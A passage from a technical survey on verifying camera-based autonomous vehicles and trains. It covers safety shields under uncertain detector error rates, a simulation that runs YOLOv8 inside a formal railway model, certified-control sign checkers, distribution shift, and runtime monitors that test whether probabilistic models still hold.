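Miao and colleagues lost little time by picking the riskiest possible state, but stricter methods can bring a system to a halt. Scarbro and Mangal measured this with shields, components that block actions that might be unsafe. Their shield tracks how likely the vehicle is to be in each state, given all the detector's past reports. Because the detector's error rates are intervals, the shield tracks a set of such estimates. It allows an action only if the action is safe enough under all of them, so the vehicle gets stuck when no action qualifies.

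They compared it with a shield that uses point estimates. One task was TaxiNet over 20 steps. The other was a grid with obstacles, where the vehicle has 50 possible states but receives only three different reports. With each shield at the setting that gave the fewest failures, the outcomes were:

| Task | Error rates | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Point estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
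| TaxiNet | Intervals | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Grid with obstacles | Point estimates | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Grid with obstacles | Intervals | 6% | 80% | 14% |

On TaxiNet, the intervals prevented failures without reducing the share of successful runs. On the grid, they prevented failures mostly by stopping the vehicle. The calculation was also too slow for two larger tasks, with 82 and 344 states. The shield's formal guarantee becomes much weaker over many steps. If every allowed action is safe with probability at least 0.95, the guaranteed probability of surviving 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

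Ignoring probabilities was worse. An earlier type of shield accounts only for which states are possible, so it treats a state with a 0.01% probability the same as one with a 49% probability. TaxiNet's errors are so varied that this shield found no safe course of action and blocked almost every run from the first step.

In another comparison on TaxiNet, with different perception data, a shield based on conformal prediction reduced failures to 12.5%, but 85.5% of runs got stuck. At a lower confidence level, 25% of runs finished safely and about three quarters failed. With the point-estimate shield, which has no guarantee against sampling error, 38% finished safely.

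## What happens when the real detector is run inside the formal model?

A modeller can connect the real detector to the formal model instead of describing its errors with rates or bounds. For a train, the model holds the train's true position and the state of every signal. A program picks a camera image that matches them, and the detector's output determines which detection event happens next. Gruteser and colleagues built such a system for the KI-LOK locomotive, after earlier entering the error rates by hand.

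### From image to event

The detector is YOLOv8, which the group trained further to recognise shunting signals. The B model runs in ProB, and SimB connects it to the network. The images come from videos of the track, which the group sorted by position and by what the signal shows. In simplified form, the simulation works like this:

```
repeat until the train is in danger or can go no farther:
  image  := random image for this position and signal state
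  answer := YOLOv8(image)
  if the checker is on and rejects the answer: answer := none

  if answer = none:                        no event
  else if answer matches the true signal:  detect_correct_signal
  else if answer = stop:                   detect_wrong_stop
  else:                                    detect_wrong_permission

  with probability 0.25: change a signal or a derailer
  with probability 0.75: update the controller, move the train
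```

The guards in the B model check whether the detector's answer is right. They allow the event for a correct detection only if the answer matches the signal's true state.

Two probabilities are still hand-coded. The group chose 25% for a change in the surroundings and 75% for a train movement, because the surroundings should change less often than the train moves. With these values, the chance of at least one change to a signal or derailer during a ten-step approach is 94%. That is probably far higher than in a real shunting yard, and it affects the results.

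### A map and a second look at each sign

The group tested two protections. The first is a safety shield based on a map of the yard. It ignores any signal detected where the map shows none. If the detector reports nothing where the map shows a signal, the shield disables the events that move the train, so the train stops in front of the signal.

The second is a checker that re-examines each detected sign with classical image processing. It follows a design that Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) proposed for cars in *Certified Control*. They wanted a runtime monitor that is verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), tolerant (intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (prevents accidents in a wide range of conditions). They argue that a monitor can't be all three if it interprets the sensor data itself. In snow, for example, a simple monitor either brakes for snowflakes or filters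 out real obstacles along with them, and a better filter is too complex to verify.

In certified control, the main system does the difficult interpretation and gives the monitor a certificate, which contains the proposed action and sensor readings as evidence that the action is safe. For driving ahead, the evidence could be a dense set of laser readings across the path, since each reading shows that nothing stands between the scanner and the point where the beam reflected. The monitor only has to check the evidence, which is much easier than finding it.

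Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) adapted the idea to railway signs in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*. Their certificate contains the image, the detected box and the class that YOLOv8 assigned to it. The signs they chose each show two semicircles, and only the angle differs: 0 degrees for stop, 45 for permission to proceed, and 90 for a third sign that also allows the train to pass. The checker works in four steps:

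1. It cuts out the box, scales it to a standard size and converts it to shades of grey.
2. It traces the outlines in the box and discards those that are too large or too small.
3. It fits a line through each remaining outline to find its angle.
4. It accepts the sign if two separate outlines have areas and angles within 20% of each other, and angles within 18 degrees of the expected one.

To evaluate the checker, they took a few photographs of signs, altered their size, sharpness and brightness, and pasted them into views from a train cab. This produced 28,283 images with 43,638 signs. They tested three sizes of YOLOv8:

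| Network | False detections without checker | With checker | Correct detections without checker | With checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The checker removed almost every false detection, but also 10% to 15% of the correct ones. Each check took about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 for the network. All 43,638 signs came from a small number of photographs, so the near-complete removal of false detections is weaker evidence than it would be if the signs had come from many photographs.

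Roßbach and Leuschel (2025) repeated the test for a journal version of *Certified control for train sign classification*, with 74,935 signs and footage from the project's industrial partners. The checker let through only 2 of 30,619 false detections across the three networks, but rejected 9% to 19% of the correct ones. For the nano network, that meant 7,661 new misses. (The published recall falls by only 2 to 5 percentage points because it leaves out signs that the checker rejected. Calculated from the raw counts, it falls by 5 to 12 points.)

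The checker itself is a prototype that its developers have not yet verified. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* (Lecomte, 2025) went further in this respect by developing a checker with the B method. A neural network proposes a path along the track, and the checker verifies that the path is physically and geometrically plausible.

### Five hundred journeys

Gruteser and colleagues simulated 500 journeys for each combination of protections. A journey was unsafe if the train entered a situation in which an accident might occur. They also tested a version in which the checker leaves reports of stop signals alone, so that it can't reject a correct one:

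| Protection | Safe journeys | Average distance | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | – |
| Checker | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Checker, not applied to stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | – |
| Shield | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Shield and checker | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |
| Shield and checker, not applied to stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |

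Without protection, a false stop signal halted the train on every journey before it was close enough to detect a real signal, so the 100% does not measure how safely the train would respond to signals.

The shield alone gave the best result among the trains that made progress. It ignored false detections in the wrong places, though it didn't reduce the total number. With the shield, 17.2% of journeys were still unsafe, which Leuschel and colleagues attribute to detector misses that the shield doesn't catch. This figure is not an estimate for a commercial train, because they did not try to make the detector as good as possible and also meant it to supply errors on which to test the method.

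### Why the checker made the shielded train less safe

Adding the checker to the shield lowered the share of safe journeys from 82.8% to 63.0%. With 500 journeys each, the margins of error are about 3 and 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the drop. Gruteser and colleagues found the cause by replaying unsafe journeys in ProB:

1. A signal shows permission to proceed. The detector reads it correctly, and the model records the permission.
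2. The signal changes back to stop while the train is approaching.
3. The detector reports the stop signal correctly, but the checker rejects the report.
4. The old permission stays on record. Since a signal is on record at the expected position, the shield doesn't stop the train.
5. The train passes the stop signal.

The checker thus turns a correct detection into a miss, and the shield offers no protection against misses at that moment. Suppose the detector recognises the changed signal in 60% of looks and gets three looks before the train passes. Without the checker, the train runs through the signal with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the checker rejects half of the correct reports, the probability rises to 0.7³, or 34%.

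The version of the checker that leaves stop signals alone supports this explanation. It brought the share of safe journeys back to 80.4%, which is within the margin of error of the result for the shield alone. The number of false detections did not fall with this version, so nearly all of them were false stop signals. The checker therefore had few false permissions, the dangerous kind of false detection, to remove. With a detector that often mistakes stop for permission, the same checker might have made the train safer.

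Rejections were also much more common than in the tests on generated images. The number of correct detections per unit of distance fell by about three quarters when the group added the checker to the shield. The group reports situations in which the checker had trouble with genuine stop signs.

One possible reason is the rule that the two angles must be within 20% of each other. If the program follows the published rule literally, the rule is strictest for the stop sign, the most important sign, because its semicircles are nearly horizontal. Angles of 2 and 3 degrees would fail because they differ by half, while a permission sign's angles of 45 and 50 degrees would pass.

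A deeper problem is that the railway checker also demands evidence for stop signals, so insufficient evidence can remove a reason to stop. In Jackson's design, the main system has to justify an action such as driving ahead, and the monitor blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient. Exempting stop signals restores this principle, but without the map, false stop signals then halt the train at once.

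Leuschel and colleagues write that the shield reduces the effect of the checker's false rejections because the train can stop at a known signal that it has not detected. This is true of a signal that the train has never detected, but the shield did not increase the number of safe journeys overall. With the checker on, 316 of 500 journeys were safe without the shield and 315 with it.

A better shield could make each permission expire unless the detector confirms it at the next look. Misses and rejections would then delay the train instead of letting it run through a stop signal. The remaining danger would be a false permission, which the checker is good at removing.

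### Safety without progress

The group measured distance because a train that doesn't move is always safe. If the six versions were ranked by safe journeys alone, the two that halted almost immediately would come first. Jackson and colleagues similarly note that a monitor that never lets the car move is sensitive but not tolerant. Distance also helps to compare the others. The train with only the shield had about one unsafe situation per 1,400 units of distance, while the train with only the checker had one per 600.

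A shield can improve both safety and progress. Vu describes an earlier experiment with the same software, in which a neural network drove a simulated car on a motorway for up to a minute. A shield blocked actions such as accelerating when another vehicle was close ahead. For one version of the network, the shield raised the share of journeys without a collision from 45.4% to 91.8%. It also raised the average distance from 876 to 1,213 metres, because fewer journeys ended early in a crash. This shield had an easier task than the one on the train because it received the positions of other vehicles from the simulator, not from a camera.

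With the shield, a second, more cautious driver had most of its collisions when the car was already at its minimum speed of 20 metres per second and the vehicle ahead was even slower. Lowering the minimum to 19 did not solve the problem, because the car sometimes fell behind all the other traffic and then avoided collisions only because there were no vehicles left to hit.

Formal proofs have the same limitation. Vu points out that a safety proof about the model can carry over to the real system if the model includes everything the system might do. A proof of progress doesn't carry over in this way, because the model may also include a journey to the destination that the real system never makes. *Planning to Stop* (2026), on certified motion plans for robots, therefore separates the two guarantees. An emergency brake ensures that the robot can abort safely, but to arrive successfully, the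 robot must also complete the planned stop at its goal.

### What random images leave out

The real network ran at every step of the train simulation, but the images came in an unrealistic order. The program drew each one at random from those that matched the train's position and the signal, regardless of the previous image. Gruteser and colleagues mention the alternative of running the network once on every image and then drawing its answers from a confusion matrix, which would have given results with the same distribution. But when the network runs live, nobody has to count errors or choose distance bands, and the results automatically include the combined effect of the detector and the checker.

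But the simulation can't reproduce errors that persist from one image to the next. On a real journey in low sun, the detector might miss a signal in every image, whereas the simulation may draw the next image from a video shot in better light. Leuschel and colleagues say that putting the AI in control makes the simulation's probabilities and timing match the AI's real behaviour. This is true at most of the detector's outputs for single images, and only if the images are representative.

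The detector also doesn't report how far away a signal is, so the program placed every detection at a fixed distance ahead of the train. The simulation therefore can't show what happens if a wrong distance estimate makes the train brake too late.

The results are also statistical estimates. Even if all 500 journeys had been safe, the true share of unsafe journeys could have been as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, six times the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the group had set for its hand-coded simulation.

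### What a full simulator would add

A simulator could generate each image from the train's current position, so that light, weather and obstacles carry over from one image to the next. CARLA already does this for cars. Gruteser and colleagues had some success with a commercial train simulator, but the simulator was difficult to synchronise with a B model that moves in discrete steps, and each journey would have needed a new copy of the program. Ordinary video can't replace a simulator because the train in it doesn't respond to the controller's braking commands.

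In *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain*, Wild, Becker and colleagues list requirements for a railway simulator, which include realistic physics, consistent data across sensors and agreement with real maps. They suggest recording a line with a sensor-equipped train and reconstructing the track and its surroundings from the data. Test designers would then add moving objects, such as a car on a level crossing, to create dangerous situations that the recording is unlikely to contain. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, a German rail programme, already uses a simulated railway for situations too dangerous for a test track. For example, it can flood sections of the simulated track to see how the system responds.

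Simulated images add a source of error, because a detector may behave differently on them than on real ones. Wild and colleagues cite experiments with German and US road maps in which detection became much worse when training and test data differed in features such as lane width, and these differences mattered more than visual realism. A simulation of a shunting yard may therefore be a better test if it matches the layout of the real yard, even if its images look less realistic.

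The safety result could shift in either direction. Unfamiliar surroundings may cause errors that would never happen on the real line. Computer-generated signs may also have cleaner outlines than real ones, and the checker would then reject too few of them.

### Cost compared with a probability table

With the shield alone, each simulated journey included about 60 detections. At 2 to 8 milliseconds per image, running the network for 500 journeys takes only a few minutes. Studying rare accidents takes much longer. If 1 journey in 100,000 is unsafe, observing about 100 unsafe journeys requires simulating 10 million, and running the network alone would take between two and eight weeks on one processor. Storing the network's outputs would avoid most of this computation for a fixed set of images, but not for a simulator that generates new ones.

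With a probability table, the network processes each test image only once, and PRISM can then calculate the probability of even very rare accidents if the model is small enough. The engineer can also vary the error rates in the table, whereas running a fixed network inside the model produces results only for that network and those images.

A search of the formal model could also have found the flaw in the shield without running the network. If the model allows a miss after a signal changes back to stop, the search should return the train's overrun as a counterexample. But it would not measure how often the checker rejects stop signals, which is what made the combined system so much worse.

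With a good simulator, an engineer could check the two methods against each other. The engineer would measure the table's values from simulated images, use them to calculate the accident probability, and then run the real detector through complete simulated journeys. If accidents were much more frequent in those journeys than calculated, the likely cause would be something missing from the table, such as misses that persist from one image to the next.

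## Does the model still hold in a new environment or during operation?

Suppose a train's detector was tested on videos shot in summer. In winter there is snow on the signals and the sun is low for much of the day, so the detector's error rates may be different. A proof based on the summer rates is still correct given those rates, but it may no longer apply to the train.

Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift when the images a detector receives in use follow a different distribution from those used to train or test it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the right answer for each input stays the same. In a semantic shift, the distribution of the labels changes, for example when a class too rare to appear in the test data turns up in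 use. In a contextual shift, the circumstances change, as when a car has to take a tunnel because a bridge is closed.

A covariate shift can change a confusion matrix even if the network stays the same. In the earlier illustration, TaxiNet misclassified right headings as left 5% of the time by day and 33.5% at dusk. If the share of taxiing at dusk grows from a fifth to a half in winter, the average error rate for right headings rises from 10.7% to 19.3%. If the error rate for straight headings stays at 0.304, the probability of two wrong turns to the right grows from 0.0325 to 0.304 × 0.193, or 0.059.

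Scarbro and Mangal distinguish deployment shift, which changes the rows of the confusion matrix, from the shift caused by a new controller, which changes how often the aircraft visits each state but leaves the rows the same. Deployment shift is more dangerous because it invalidates the model. Separate models for bright and dark images help only with conditions that somebody foresaw.

### Comparing new error rates with old intervals

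In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin measure how well an existing model fits a new environment. Their method has three steps:

1. They collect pairs of true and estimated states in the original environment and build an interval MDP, with a Clopper-Pearson interval for each error rate.
2. A model checker computes the lowest probability of safety that these intervals allow, written 1 − β.
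3. They collect new pairs in the new environment and calculate how probable it is that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. This probability is 1 − γ.

For the original environment, the result is a nested guarantee:

Pr_data [ Pr_run(safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α.

The inner probability concerns the runs of the vehicle. The outer one concerns the data collection: if engineers repeated it many times, the intervals would contain the true error rates in at least a share 1 − α of cases. For the new environment, the guarantee becomes

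Pr_belief [ Pr_run(safe in the new environment) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − γ.

With 1 − γ = 0.9 and 1 − β = 0.99, for instance, an engineer could be 90% confident that at least 99% of runs in the new environment will be safe. The "belief" here is a probability distribution over the possible error rates, which the new data update. (The published formula takes the outer probability over the new data, but the proof takes it over the belief, so γ also depends on what the engineer assumed beforehand.)

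The group chose this approach over an ordinary hypothesis test because such a test would only detect a statistically significant difference between the environments. A small difference can be significant and still leave every error rate inside its interval, and the old safety result then holds.

### One state and twenty looks

The belief for each state is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. It has one parameter for each possible report. All parameters start at 1, so every combination of probabilities is equally likely at first, and each new observation adds 1 to the parameter for the report observed.

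Take the detector that missed 10 obstacles in 100 looks, with an interval for its miss rate from 0.049 to 0.176. In a new environment it misses 2 obstacles in 20 looks. The parameters go from (1, 1) to (3, 19), and the belief about the miss rate q has a density proportional to

q² × (1 − q)¹⁸.

About 66% of this distribution lies between 0.049 and 0.176, so the confidence for this state is 66%. Other results would give:

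| New data | Parameters (miss, detection) | Share inside the old interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 13% |
| 2 misses in 20 looks | 3, 19 | 66% |
| 20 misses in 200 looks | 21, 181 | over 99% |
| 5 misses in 20 looks | 6, 16 | 15% |
| No misses in 20 looks | 1, 21 | 33% |

With only 20 looks, even a detector that performs exactly as before gets a modest score. A detector that has improved scores worse, because its miss rate has probably fallen below the interval. If an extra miss never makes the vehicle safer, the engineer can avoid giving a detector a lower score for improving by replacing the lower bound with zero. The crash probability is highest at the upper bound, so the five-look vehicle's maximum stays at 0.00017, while the confidence after 20 looks without a miss rises from 33% to 98%.

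The starting values matter more when there are more possible reports. In one example from the group's mountain car study, the position error falls into one of 11 ranges. For one state, the counts are 3, 7, 11 and 7 in four ranges and zero in the other seven. Adding the starting value of 1 to each range raises the total from 28 to 39. Under the resulting belief, the seven ranges where no errors occurred have a combined probability of 7/39, or 18%, on average.

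A larger original data set also narrows the interval, making it less likely to contain the miss rate in a new environment. If the detector had missed 10,000 obstacles in 100,000 looks, its interval would run from about 9.8% to 10.2%, and a miss rate of 11% in a new environment would fall outside it. Clopper-Pearson intervals account only for sampling error, so they contain the miss rate in a changed environment only by luck.

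The check also can't detect a change in how long misses last. If fog makes misses persist but the overall miss rate stays at 10%, the counts look the same as before, although the five-look vehicle's crash probability may have risen to 0.041.

### A waypoint and a mountain car

Peper and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot that must come within 2 units of a waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers. The robot knows its own position, but its estimate of the waypoint's position is noisy, and more so from far away. The group divided the area into 576 square tiles and collected 200 estimates in each. The guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the corner farthest from the waypoint and 84% from the closest of ten starting points.

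They then added a constant offset to the estimates to simulate a shift and recorded 1,000 new runs in each environment:

| Environment | Runs that succeeded | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| No offset (four data sets) | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Offset of 2.45 | 50.5% | 0% |
| Offset of 2.60 | 26.3% | 0% |
| Offset of 3.00 | 2.5% | 0% |

The method distinguished all ten shifted environments from the four unshifted data sets. But the researchers counted an environment as shifted only if its success rate was clearly below the model checker's range, which started at 58%. They left out smaller offsets because they could not label them with certainty. The test shows that the method detects an error large enough to make the robot fail about half the time, but not whether it would detect one that causes failure in 1 run out of 10.

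The size of the tiles affected the results strongly:

| Tile width | Guaranteed safety | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% | 41% |

The robot and its sensor were the same throughout. Large tiles make the model include many movements that the real robot never makes, and a low guarantee may result only from these extra movements. In both of the group's studies, the models contained every transition of the real system, but the real system did not use about four-fifths of the models' transitions.

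The second study used Mountain Car, with a neural network that estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 tiles and about 23,000 transitions, and took roughly five minutes to build. The guaranteed probability of reaching the goal within 200 steps was 99.91% from two starting points on the slope near the goal, with the car already moving fast towards it. These starts avoid the swinging back and forth that makes the task difficult.

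For validation, the group recorded 50 further runs with the same image noise as before. They confirmed a trade-off also seen with the waypoint. A stricter confidence level widens the intervals, which makes the model more likely to apply but lowers the safety it guarantees. Since the noise did not change, this study doesn't show whether the method would detect a shift in camera images.

### The median can hide the dangerous states

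Each state has its own confidence value, and the group had to combine hundreds of them into one. They used the median because a few states with little data hardly affect it. The minimum would be more cautious, but it would mostly reflect where data are scarce. A tile with hardly any new data gets a low value regardless of how the detector performs there, as did the state described above, which had no data and scored 13%.

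The median confidence also hardly changes when the detector becomes much worse in only a few states, and those may be the states that matter. Suppose the five-look vehicle has a separate miss rate for each look, each with an upper bound of 0.176. In the new environment, the first three rates are still 10%, but glare near the obstacle raises the last two to 90%. With plenty of data, the confidence is close to 100% for the first three looks and close to 0% for the last two, so the median is close to 100%. The crash probability is now 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.00081, nearly five times the highest value that the model allows.

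The theorem does not cover the median, because it requires the error rates of all states to lie inside their intervals at the same time. The paper presents it as a guarantee for its most conservative method, which uses the minimum, but even the minimum overstates the confidence in the whole model. The beliefs for different states are independent, so the confidence in the whole model is the product of the confidences for the individual states. If each of 576 states had a confidence of 99%, the product would be 0.3%. The engineer would need about 99.99% for each state to be 95% confident in the whole model.

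The waypoint results are far from that. In the best of the four unshifted data sets, half of the states scored 78% or less. If the data covered 100 tiles, the product of their scores would be below 1 in 100,000. The median is still useful as a warning signal, but it can't replace 1 − γ in the guarantee.

One remedy is to check fewer states, and Peper and colleagues suggest concentrating on those that contribute most to the verification result. For the vehicle in glare, these would include the last detection attempts before it reaches the obstacle, so an engineer could focus testing on them.

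### Checking assumptions without true labels

Validation before deployment requires the true state for every image. During operation the true state is usually unknown, because a vehicle that had a reliable record of the pedestrians its detector missed could use that record instead of the detector. Monitors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, TaxiNet's run-time monitor checks individual images for suspicious neuron values.

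Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, connect such evidence to the proof. They point out that an engineer can't tell from an anomaly alarm for a strange image of a stop sign how much a guarantee against collisions is affected. So they start from the proof and write a logical formula of assumptions that together ensure safety. A separate monitor for each assumption estimates the probability that it holds. They calibrate the monitors so that when a monitor gives 0.8, its assumption holds in about 80% of cases. A function then combines the estimates.

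Suppose a proof needs two assumptions, and the monitors give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The product is 0.72 and the average is 0.85. The probability that both assumptions hold can't exceed 0.8, so the average is too optimistic. The product is correct if the assumptions are independent; otherwise the true probability can be anywhere from 0.7 to 0.8. The group proved bounds on the calibration error of both functions, but bounded overconfidence only for the product.

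In tests with a mountain car and an underwater vehicle, the combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and successfully predicted safety violations. During operation, they need only the system's observations, but to calibrate them, engineers need runs in which they know whether each assumption held. A new environment can make this calibration inaccurate, just as it can make a confusion matrix inaccurate.

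Disagreement between detectors is another source of evidence. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) compares the outputs of different parts of a car's perception system, such as a lidar detector and a camera detector. One of its algorithms searches for the smallest set of faults that explains all the disagreements. If the lidar and radar detectors agree but the camera detector contradicts them, the smallest such set is a single fault in the camera detector.

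In simulated drives with the Apollo software, their monitors warned early enough to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios, and typically ran in less than five milliseconds. The monitors don't need true labels during operation. But if every detector misses the same pedestrian, the monitors have no disagreement to detect. They are therefore weakest when the detectors' failures are correlated, which is also when multiplying error rates is most misleading.

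### Betting against the model

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) presents a monitor that directly tests whether a system still behaves as an interval model predicts. The monitor places imaginary bets against the model. It starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by a payoff after each observation. The payoffs must be fair, meaning the capital can't grow on average under any probabilities the model allows.

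For the detector with a miss rate between 0.049 and 0.176, the capital could double after each miss and shrink to 78% after each detection. The average factor is highest at the upper bound, where it is

0.176 × 2 + 0.824 × 0.78 = 0.995.

The bet is therefore fair, so if the monitor raises an alarm when the capital reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/20, however long the vehicle drives. A monitor that repeated an ordinary significance test after every look at the data would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

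If the true miss rate has risen to 40%, this bet raises the alarm after about 23 looks on average. A small change takes much longer to detect. At a miss rate of 20%, this bet loses money, and even the best fixed bet would need around 1,600 looks. Kurečka and colleagues avoid having to choose a single bet by averaging over many, so that the successful ones come to dominate.

Their monitor can also use other information, such as position. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line of cells, and the model puts each move's probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. Wind raises the probability to 0.95 for moves to the right and lowers it to 0.55 for moves to the left. If both directions are equally common, the overall success rate is 0.75, which is within the model's range, so a monitor that only counts successes misses the wind, while one that also tracks direction can detect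 it. In 925 tests across 23 environments, Kurečka and colleagues generally detected mismatches faster than earlier methods, and using such additional information greatly reduced the number missed.

The monitor must observe the quantity that the model predicts, which is difficult for a detector. An agent can observe which cell it has reached, but a vehicle can't observe its detector's misses as they happen. It can find some of them later from a recording. If the detector reports a stationary obstacle at 20 metres, the recording will show whether it missed the same obstacle at 40 metres. This count excludes obstacles that the detector never reports, so the estimated miss rate will be too low.

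*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a slower network re-examines 10,000 recorded frames and finds misses in 4% of them. People then check 500 frames and find misses in 7%, while the slower network found misses in 4% of the same 500. The monitor adds the difference of 3 percentage points to the slower network's 4% for the whole recording and estimates a miss rate of 7%. Methods that use no true labels need assumptions about the network's calibration to limit false alarms. The published tests cover image classification, language models and telecommunications, not vehicles.

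### Estimating risk and blocking actions

Other methods use a model during operation to estimate the current risk. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) uses interval hidden Markov models. In a hidden Markov model, the monitor can't observe the state, only a signal that depends on it. The interval version gives the probabilities ranges, which are learned from simulated runs with known states. During operation, the monitor uses the signals to compute the highest risk that any probabilities within those ranges allow.

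For example, an aircraft is about to land, and the probability that a vehicle is on the runway is between 2% and 10%, with a best estimate of 5%. The detector reports "clear" for 20% of occupied runways and 95% of empty ones. After a "clear" report, the best estimate gives a risk of

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 1.1%,

while the highest value in the range gives 2.3%. If the landing must be aborted above 2%, only the cautious monitor raises the alarm.

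In a benchmark with two robots, a monitor that used point estimates gave too low a risk for almost half of the signal sequences. The interval monitor almost always gave too high a risk, which is the safer error. It took about 20 milliseconds per risk estimate in a similar benchmark, compared with 1.8 for the point-estimate monitor. The interval monitor also underestimated risks in a version of snakes and ladders with part of the state withheld. For the largest airport model that finished within the time limit, every method's estimates were far from the correct risk.

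The shields that Scarbro and Mangal designed go further and block actions. They give a small example with two states, in which an action is safe only in state 1. From past reports, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. A new report arrives that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54,

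and the highest is 0.87. If the shield requires 0.6, it blocks the action. A shield that used the middle of each range would calculate 0.73 and allow it.

This shield, too, needs labelled data only in advance. In use, it needs the detector's reports and the vehicle's actions. For TaxiNet, it did better in simulation than its guarantee of a 36% chance of avoiding failure over 20 steps. In one set of 200 runs with the same setting, 66% avoided failure. In another set, where an optimiser searched the intervals for the error rates most harmful to the vehicle, 73% did.

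Both sets of runs used error rates inside the intervals, so they show how the shield performs under sampling error, but not when fog pushes a rate outside the intervals. Neither the risk monitor nor the shield would detect that its model was no longer valid. An engineer could add a betting monitor to detect this, if it has something reliable to observe.

### Updating the model after a change

After an alarm, the vehicle still needs a way to choose its next action. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates the model during operation and runs PRISM again. An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers designed a system. In the paper's example, an autonomous ship sails among two types of crewed vessel. A situation specifies how many vessels of each type are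 nearby and how soon the ship could collide with one.

The SAVE method counts how often one situation follows another and updates the transition probabilities. If PRISM finds that the ship now violates a safety requirement, SAVE blocks the most dangerous situation, so that the ship may not continue from it, and calculates again. It repeats this until the requirements hold or it reaches a limit. In practice, the ship makes an emergency stop when it enters a blocked situation.

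SAVE restored compliance with the requirements in 14 of 20 variants with random disturbances, while a fixed controller violated them in all 20. But the requirements were very loose, and one allowed up to a 95% probability of a near collision within the next 50 situations. Blocking a situation also removes all later failures from the model, which assumes that an emergency stop is always possible and safe.

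The ship identifies its situation using its own detectors. If they miss a vessel, SAVE records fewer vessels than are present and updates the model with wrong data. A shift that makes the detectors miss more vessels could therefore make the updated model look safer.

### How often do researchers state the assumption?

All these checks require someone to write the assumption down first. Li and colleagues count "no distribution shift" as a proper assumption, because it can be true and a test could show it to be false.

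More than half of the labels in the survey concerned modelling, such as how a system is simplified (35.5%) or whether the model is valid (14.3%), while only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety guarantees than of those supporting performance or feasibility guarantees, although a missed obstacle is mainly a safety problem. The surveyed papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly.

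The survey counts the assumptions researchers stated, so it doesn't measure how often anyone checks an assumption in a deployed system. Some assumptions about perception may also have been counted under the broad label for modelling, and researchers may have left others out of their papers because of page limits. According to the survey, its search terms probably favoured work on modelling and verification over studies of perception or deployment.

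They recommend that papers state the detection rate a guarantee requires and show how the guarantee changes if the detector falls short. For the five-look vehicle with independent misses, a paper could state that the vehicle crashes in at most 1 in 5,900 approaches if the miss rate stays below 17.6%, 1 in 3,100 if it reaches 20%, and 1 in 98 if it reaches 40%.
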